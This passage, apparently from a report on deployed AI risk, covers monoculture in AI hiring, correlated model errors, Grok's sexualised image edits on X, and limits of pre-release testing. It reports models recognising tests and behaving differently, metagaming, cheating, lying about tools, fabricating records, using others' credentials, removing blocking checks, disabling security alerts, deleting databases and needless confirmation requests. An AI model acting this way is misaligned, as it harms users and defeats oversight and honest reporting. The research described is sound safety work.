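Each employer makes as many mistakes in the second case as in the first, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference. The average applicant also still receives one wrongful rejection in ten applications. But nearly everyone gets an interview somewhere in the first case, whereas a tenth of the qualified applicants get none in the second.

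Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop, for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. It points out that applicants can be shut out of a whole market when the shared algorithm rates their application poorly.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

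$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every decision-maker fails}}{\text{product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates}}.$$

Independent mistakes give $H = 1$. In the example above, the shared tool gives $H = 0.1 / 0.1^{10}$, or one billion. The researchers call a high value *outcome homogenisation* and tested whether shared components cause it.

The first experiment used simple prediction models trained on 1,000 German credit records and on American census data covering 3.6 million people. The census models predicted whether a person had a job, an income above a set level, or health insurance. Models for different questions learned either from the same people's records or from separate random samples of the same size. Over 25 repetitions of each set-up, sharing data generally increased the number of people whom every model failed, although the models' error rates were almost identical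 in the two set-ups. There were exceptions, partly because such people are few and their number varies from run to run.

The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where $H$ stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only racial groups' average results could miss it.

In their second experiment, Bommasani and colleagues built image classifiers either from scratch or on top of CLIP, a large pretrained model. They expected the classifiers that shared CLIP to fail the same people more often, but the ones built from scratch did. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers built on it from picking up the quirks of a small dataset. Sharing a model therefore does not always lead to shared failures, at least in classifiers of that period.

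### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing a different developer's model from its competitors would help an employer avoid the problem only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared different models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at cases in which two models were both wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on correct answers.

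In one set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were about 60% and 33%. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are nearly right and models are more likely to choose them. But models from the same company agreed more often than others did, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, switching to another developer may therefore offer less protection against shared errors.

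Language models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Twenty models rated 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of its list. With 20 employers and one job description, the share of applicants whom nobody interviewed depends heavily on how the employers rank them:

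| How the 20 employers rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Each at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen model | About 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The first and last figures follow from arithmetic. With random rankings, an applicant misses every list with probability $0.75^{20}$, and with one shared ranking, the bottom three-quarters of applicants miss every list. A mixture of models leaves out far fewer people than a single model, but still many more than independent judgement would. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, and no sensible employer would rank at random.

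When employers' decisions are correlated, applying to more of them also helps less. In a version of the simulation where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one if employers ranked at random, but only about twice as likely if all employers used the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which treats shared errors mathematically, also makes the point that trying another place protects people much less than they would expect.

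In these simulations, a shared model also benefited the applicants who got jobs, who tended to get ones they preferred because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. The number of jobs was fixed, so about as many people found work as before. The employers did worse, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

### A controlled hiring experiment

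*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines whether particular groups lose out, which Kim and colleagues did not. It tests ten open models from ten companies, each in two versions. The *base* version has only learned to continue text, while the *post-trained* version has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

The researchers generated 760 test cases across 76 occupations, using patterns from real vacancies and career profiles. Each case contained a vacancy and two candidates, and the model had to choose one to call back. One candidate appeared in eight variants that differed only in the name, which suggested race and sex, and the graduation year, which suggested an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model version judged every variant 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed half the time, and so made 121,600 decisions.

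A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model had tossed a coin once for each candidate, 11 in 1,024 candidates, or about 1%, would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

Most of that increase arose because post-trained models paid more attention to how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy, not because of prejudice. The models therefore agreed more often about who was stronger, and it is not unjust for a weak candidate to lose repeatedly to a better one. However, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Agreement about qualifications cannot explain that difference, since the older and younger versions had the same qualifications.

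Post-training appears to have worsened the bias against older candidates. It lowered their chances by 3.6 percentage points on average and reduced them in eight of the ten models. The largest drop was in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no age bias to a 10-point disadvantage for older candidates. In one family of models for which intermediate versions were available, the bias grew in the same stage of training that most improved the model's judgement of qualifications, so a developer could not skip that stage without losing the improvement.

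The models tended to favour black and female candidates slightly. Most earlier audits of hiring models looked at race and sex, and such an audit would have missed the group these models disadvantaged most.

The experiment used short generated profiles instead of full résumés, and none of the models had more than 35 billion parameters. Real employers also choose from more than two people and may combine the score with other information. The 17.3% is therefore better treated as evidence that companies training models separately can arrive at the same bias, not as an estimate of how many people the real job market shuts out.

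### Grok's public replies on X

At the turn of 2026, Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people who had not asked it for anything. xAI then also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs on X with short requests to Grok, for example to put a woman in a bikini. Grok posted the edited picture in the same thread.

People could already edit photographs in this way, and apps that undress people in pictures already existed, but somebody had to save the photograph, find a tool, make the picture and then publish it. On X, a user could do all of this with a one-sentence request. The result appeared to people already looking at the original, often including the woman in it, and other users could see the request and copy it. Testing the model by itself would have shown whether it made such pictures, but not how many people would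 ask for them or see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

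The estimates differ partly because the campaign group also counted men and children. Its figure for children is less certain than its total, since the estimate of 23,000 in 4.6 million is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The group did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so its total includes an unknown number of pictures of invented or consenting people, though even a large correction would leave a great many victims.

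On 9 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to request images in replies, and some days later it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. One company group trained the model, built the product and ran the network, so it could see and change nearly everything, and the problem did not come from a chain divided among companies. The people in the photographs could only delete their pictures or complain.

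### Whether a human reviewer prevents the harm

Nobody reviewed Grok's pictures before they appeared. Employers often answer worries about hiring tools by saying that a person makes the final decision.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested that reply in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

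The participants were not choosing colleagues and faced no consequences for a bad choice, so professional recruiters might resist more, though having to read hundreds of applications quickly might make them resist less.

A weak reviewer can still help when many employers share a tool. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects a tenth of qualified applicants, and a reviewer at each of ten employers independently upholds a wrong rejection with probability $f$. The chance that all ten turn the same person down is

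$$0.1 \times f^{10}.$$

If reviewers uphold 90% of the wrong rejections, each employer's error rate falls only from 10% to 9%, but the chance of ten rejections falls from 10% to about 3.5%, because the applicant needs only one reviewer to disagree. If reviewers uphold half, the chance of ten rejections falls to about 0.01%. The calculation assumes that reviewers don't share prejudices and, above all, that they read the rejected applications. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist leaves every wrong rejection in place ($f = 1$).

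### Correcting a shared model

When employers share a model instead of using separate tools, a developer that finds and repairs a bias can fix it for all of them at once, whereas retraining thousands of recruiters takes years and may not work. However, a builder that has fine-tuned an older version of the model does not get the repair until it fine-tunes the new one. Staufer and colleagues note that when most agents depend on a few families of models, evaluators can concentrate on those few, but they warn that the same dependence spreads outages and safety regressions across those agents.

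Human recruiters also discriminate. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment by Kline and colleagues in which employers called back black applicants 2.1% less often than white ones. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the same research found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of this bias, so an applicant rejected by a prejudiced firm had a fair chance of finding a fairer one. Replacing those recruiters with one mildly biased model could reduce total discrimination but make it harder for any one person to escape.

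Somebody has to notice a fault before the model can be repaired, and the divided chain makes that harder. Bone and colleagues argue that individual firms cannot easily identify a bias they share, and they want regulators to run standard audits that compare decisions across firms. Much of the data needed to compare the models themselves already exists. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards test hundreds of models on the same questions, so their organisers could publish how often the models fail together as well as how often each one fails.

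## Why tests before release miss failures in use

Developers test their models heavily before release but still discover many failures only when people use the products. A test may include too few trials for a rare failure to appear. Its conditions may differ from those in a real product, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Running more trials makes rare failures easier to find but does not correct for unrealistic test conditions.

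### Too few trials

Suppose an airline's refund assistant pays the wrong person in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance that the airline sees this at least once in 1,000 test conversations is

$$1-0.99999^{1000} \approx 1\%.$$

The airline's test will almost certainly find no wrong payments, but the airline can expect about 100 in ten million real conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one before release, it would need about 300,000 test conversations, and someone would have to check them all.

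*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test. Testers normally send each query once and record whether the model failed. But a model's output is partly random, so the same query sent 10,000 times may produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, $p$. Two queries that both passed can have very different values of $p$, and the highest values in a test indicate how close the model came to failing.

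Their method uses those highest values to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

1. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper limit, so extending a trend in scores never takes $p$ above 1.
2. Define $Q(n)$ as the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. This is roughly the score of the worst query among $n$.
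3. Assume that, at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score follows a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$. The statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect this.
4. The share of queries above $Q(n)$ is $1/n$ by definition, so
$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b.$$
5. Since $\log(1/n) = -\log n$, rearranging gives
$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$
6. Estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test, choose a larger $n$, and convert the result back with $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

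The paper prints the formula in step 5 with $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$, which does not follow from the line above it.

For example, suppose the worst query has $p = 0.000001$ among 100 and $p = 0.0001$ among 1,000. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.405. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, bring the score to −1.41, and

$$p = e^{-e^{1.41}} \approx 0.017.$$

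No query in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in sixty. This forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve, since a straight line through the logarithms of $p$ itself would have reached $p = 1$ at the same point. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% for the worst of the original 100 queries, but the measured value was one in a million.

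Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and forecasting the worst cases from small samples. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

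The researchers also varied the system prompt instead of the query, which is closer to what happens when thousands of builders use one model. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine and forecast how likely the worst one was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and the answer a model chooses can differ from what it does with tools.

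All of this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The airline could come close by testing on its own past conversations, but real queries might change if a dishonest customer found a wording that worked and posted it online. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts or attackers who adapt. They also could not check forecasts for the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

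### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating a prompt takes tens of thousands of answers. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with less computation.

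They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, collect answers from that version, and give each answer a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the answer in the original model}}{\text{probability of the answer in the unsafe version}}.$$

If a harmful answer has a 0.01% chance in the original model and a 50% chance in the unsafe version, its weight is the ratio of the two, 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful. Adding their weights and dividing by 500, with harmless answers counted as zero, gives 0.0001, the correct probability. Across the benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition. It requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester cannot use it on a closed model.

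Angell and colleagues also show that testing each query only once can be misleading. They put 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each answering 1.6% of the queries harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%. A short program can repeat a query that many times, though few people would do so by hand.

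Small changes in a question's wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question to ask how people could spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", the chance rose to 19%. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, none of them intended as an attack. A test that includes only one version of each question can therefore miss a serious weakness, even if it repeats that version thousands of times.

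With many rewordings, estimates based on results from 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, the researchers split the queries at random, so nearly every query in the larger group probably closely resembled one in the smaller group. Real users also ask about things that no tester has thought of.

### Replaying real conversations

Many safety tests consist of prompts written or chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. A 10% failure rate on such prompts gives little idea of the rate in ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI described an alternative it calls *deployment simulation*, which uses an unreleased model to replay past real conversations.

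Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. The share of bad replies was their forecast. After release, the researchers graded real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

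The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. It excluded conversations with attached files and all data from the developer API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding tool Codex. The main results are therefore about chatbots and may not apply to embedded applications or agents, where much of the risk lies.

For chatbots, the simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, made of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%), though this is a small sample. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases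 and the existing test in 16.

The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, measured on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so assuming that rates would not change from one model to the next would also have got the ordering mostly right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than that assumption. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

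Four of the categories show where it helped and where it failed. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have worked out from the old rate. But it forecast that *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had run a search, would nearly disappear. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and assuming no change would have produced a much smaller error.

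To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from that environment, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect their software for generating replies differed from the software ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this.

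They had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and they corrected mistakes in the comparison figures after looking. They therefore do not treat the final advantage over the existing test as confirmed.

Outsiders such as regulators or universities cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they could run a similar test with public ones. Repeating the exercise with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, a fairly small loss of accuracy.

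### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's old conversation is harder to continue because its tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees.

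In one test of realism, a judge model saw a real ending and a simulated ending of the same run and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. An improved simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With that simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

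Misbehaviour rates in replayed GPT-5.4 runs were also similar to those in the real runs. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report how these compared with its later behaviour, so there is less evidence for the agent method than for the chat method. OpenAI also had the complete code for these runs, which a developer will rarely have when an agent works inside another company's systems.

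### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Other software searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen.

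| Measure | Tests of alignment | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that it is a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The separate copy's near-perfect score measures what the model can detect when asked, and the model may notice less while working. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

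More recent models seem to act more often on the awareness that they are being tested. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in autumn 2026, Anthropic audited the model in simulated situations and examined its internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

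As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects, the 43% does not reveal how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If $w$ is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, the measured failure rate is

$$r_{\text{test}} = w\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose the model recognises 43% of test cases as tests ($w$ = 43%), and fails 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not. The test gives a failure rate of 6.6%, while the rate in real use is close to 10%. If the two rates are swapped, the test gives 5.4% and the real rate is close to 2%. The same level of awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

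Models can do better or worse in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked at comparable situations in anonymised Codex records. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

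Whether models respected the warning depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They respected it 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, but only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. That mistake is understandable if the warning appears in a file or a tool result, where models have learned to distrust instructions. The test only approximately matched real cases and got the rates wrong, but according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on it also tended to do better in use, so it was still useful for comparing models.

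*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small outside experiment, found the opposite effect. peralice gave agents a task that tempted them to cheat, and told some of them in an opening line that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a developer cannot assume that a new model will respond to signs of a test as the previous one did.

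Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests will not catch every case in which it recognises one. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it did not say so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) studied open-weight models and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. It also examined their internal activations and found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing names and file paths to an implausible task may therefore do little to stop a model from recognising a test.

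Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts, but Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company still thinks its models may recognise tests more often than the company can detect. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

### How one builder tests before release

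A builder has an advantage over a developer here, because it knows which product it is testing. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates conversations before it lets a new version of its customer-service agent talk to customers. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe the process:

1. A simulator called Snowglobe creates artificial customers with different problems and ways of speaking.
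2. The new agent talks to them and calls its usual tools. The simulator intercepts each call and returns an invented but consistent result, so no real card or account changes.
3. A model grades the conversations, and Nubank compares the results with those of the current agent.
4. Versions that pass go to a live test with some of the real customers.

The researchers checked the simulator on four versions of an older agent that customers had already used. The simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, and the simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions. With only four versions, though, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

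The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. An agent that handles long explanations well may do badly with a customer who types only a few words and leaves.

Even so, the simulation prevented some bad releases. The first version of Nubank's new card-management agent unnecessarily transferred 22.4% of simulated customers to human staff. Three of the next four versions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and never reached customers. The last version reached 16.0% and went to a live test, where the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the older agent. Customer satisfaction, measured as the share of promoters minus the share of detractors, rose by 36.69 points.

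These gains cannot all be credited to simulation, because the older agent handled a narrower range of requests. Two of the researchers also work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. A more specific example comes from when Nubank later replaced the agent's underlying model. In simulation, the leading candidate failed to retrieve status information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. Nubank reduced these failures by changing the prompt before the live test.

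The simulator invents the tools' responses, so it does not test the real software behind them. A simulator like Nubank's could have shown that PocketOS's agent would request a deletion, but not that the token gave access to the live database. An airline that tested its refund assistant this way would need to check separately that the payment system enforced the cap on refunds.

### Which failures tests can forecast

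Tests work best for failures that are fairly common and visible in a single reply, when the product and its users have changed little. The audit that Williams and colleagues planned for GPT-5.4 could reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 conversations, assuming that their software detected any behaviour that appeared ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Jones and colleagues' method can give early warning of some rarer failures, but only if the dangerous queries resemble those in the test.

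Old conversations cannot show how people will use a tool that did not exist at the time. Williams and colleagues say that even oversampling risky conversations would not solve this. Tests of one model in one conversation also miss harm from many uses combined, such as X users copying each other's requests to Grok or ten employers rejecting the same applicant.

Tests can catch other failures, but only if someone has thought to look for them. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. A test for this is easy to write now, but before the incident few testers would have thought to check whether an instruction about Slack messages could lead an agent to disable security alerts.

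OpenAI tries to find such cases by giving auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the agents are deliberately looking for failures.

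Failures found in use can also improve later tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It reports that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour when use resumed. Such tests protect people from repeated failures, but those affected the first time depend on how quickly somebody notices and corrects the fault.

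## How the speed of deployment affects control

To correct a fault in a deployed model, somebody has to notice it and find the cause, the developer or the builder has to make a fix, and the fix has to reach every product that has the fault. *Correction time* is the time from the fault's first appearance in use until the last of these steps is complete. Fast deployment doesn't necessarily lengthen correction time, but more people encounter the fault before it is corrected.

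### From a fault to its fix

A chatbot user who reads a bad answer can report it at once. In an embedded application, other software may read the output, and the people it harms may see nothing unusual. A wrongly rejected job applicant gets an ordinary rejection letter. Even a company that monitors its own agents can be slow to notice a problem. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion.

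Finding the cause of a fault takes longer in a deployed product because the model is only one of its parts. If an airline's system issues a wrong refund, the error may come from the model, the system prompt, an outdated policy document or the payment software. The model's developer, the company that built the product and the airline each hold only some of the records. The fault may also not recur when an engineer repeats the conversation, because a model's output is partly random.

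The speed of a fix depends on who makes it. A builder can rewrite a prompt or lower a refund cap in an afternoon. Retraining the model takes longer, because the developer must test it again in case fixing one fault has caused another.

Fixes also take longer when many faults arrive at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. Epoch says only that AI "appears" to be finding these flaws at scale, and they were in software generally, but the same could happen with faults in models. If better tools find 1,500 faults in a month and a team can repair only 400, 1,100 remain at the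 end of the month.

The last step is getting the fix into every product. A developer can replace a model on its own servers in a day, but many builders keep their products on a specific dated version so that the model's behaviour doesn't change without warning. A builder that fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one. If the developer published the weights, it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers.

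### How growth multiplies failures

Suppose a builder sells a refund assistant to many airlines, and the assistant misreads one unusual fare rule. The airlines' accountants notice after 30 days, when they check the month's refunds. Finding the cause takes 14 days, fixing it takes 7, and the last airline installs the new version 9 days later, so the correction time is 60 days.

A simple illustrative model gives the number of wrong refunds in that period. Let $N$ be the number of uses a day when the fault appears, $p$ the chance of a failure in each use, $D$ the number of days in which use doubles, and $L$ the correction time in days. On day $t$ the assistant handles $N \times 2^{t/D}$ uses, so the total number of failures before the fix is

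$$F = \int_0^L pN\,2^{t/D}\,dt = \frac{pND\,(2^{L/D}-1)}{\ln 2}.$$

With 100,000 uses a day and one failure in 100,000, the fault causes one failure on the first day. The totals are:

| Growth in use | Failures if correction takes 60 days | Failures if it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 30 days | 130 | 43 |
| Doubles every 120 days | 72 | 33 |
| None | 60 | 30 |

Checking refunds every day instead of every month would roughly halve the correction time and, if use stayed constant, the number of failures. If use doubled every month, it would cut failures by about two-thirds, because most of them would have come in the second month. Quick correction is therefore most valuable for the fastest-growing products, whose builders are probably also the busiest.

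In the model, correction time is fixed, but heavier use can reveal a fault sooner. Suppose the airlines notice the fault after 30 wrong refunds, however long that takes, and the remaining steps still take 30 days. Without growth, they notice on day 30, and the total is again 60 wrong refunds. If use doubles every 30 days, they notice on about day 23, but the total is about 103. With faster growth, the airlines notice about a week sooner, but many more refunds go wrong while engineers find the cause and install the fix.

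These totals don't reflect how severe each failure is. A wrong refund may cost $200, whereas one failure at PocketOS deleted a company's database. For faults that severe, whether the agent had the power to do the damage matters more than how many times it is used while the fault is being corrected.

### A new model before the old one is fixed

A developer may release a new model while people are still correcting a fault in the old one. If the new model doesn't have the fault, switching to it fixes the problem. But the fault may carry over, as the deletion of live databases did from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. The new model may also have faults of its own, as did the candidate that Nubank tested for its customer-service agent.

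When a developer releases a new model, the old model's record of failures is a poor guide to how the new one will fail. A prompt that worked around a fault in the old model may be useless or harmful with the new one, so engineers have to check each workaround again. Some builders stay with the old version, so the developer has two models to correct.

Release dates collected by Epoch AI indicate that little time passes between models. Leaving aside smaller and specialised versions, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and, in April 2026, GPT-5.5, with an average of 65 days between releases. Anthropic's releases from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 were 62 days apart on average.

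If every release brings one new serious fault, the average number of uncorrected faults is

$$\frac{\text{correction time}}{\text{time between releases}}.$$

If correcting a serious fault takes 60 days and each release brings one, releases every 65 days leave a serious fault uncorrected about 92% of the time. With releases every 180 days, the figure is 33%. If correction takes 90 days and releases come every 65, the faults overlap, and on average about 1.4 are uncorrected at once. Not every release brings a serious fault, however. A builder may also skip releases until the developer retires the version it uses, but it then goes without any fixes they contain.

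### The cost of withdrawing a model

Switching off a faulty model stops its failures at once, but doing so becomes harder as people come to depend on the model. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time its effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*.

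An airline that has just introduced a refund assistant still has the employees who used to handle refunds. Two years later, many of them have left and the rest have forgotten the procedure. Other software reads the assistant's records, and customers expect an answer within a minute. Suppose a fault now costs the airline $6,000 a month and will take two months to fix. If having employees handle refunds again for those two months would cost $80,000, the airline will keep the assistant running and accept the $12,000 loss. It would have switched the assistant off in the first month, when going back to employees might have cost $5,000.

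The builder or operator has even less reason to withdraw a faulty model if the fault harms outsiders. An employer whose screening tool wrongly rejects applicants loses little from the mistakes, but would have to hire people to read applications if it stopped using the tool.

A developer that withdraws a model used in many products also interrupts the products that work properly. This makes withdrawal harder when most agents depend on three families of models, although builders can return to the previous version if the developer keeps it available.

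Law can be slower still. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss what scholars call the "pacing problem", in which technology often advances faster than law and regulation. A regulator may therefore finish writing rules for a kind of product after many organisations already depend on it.

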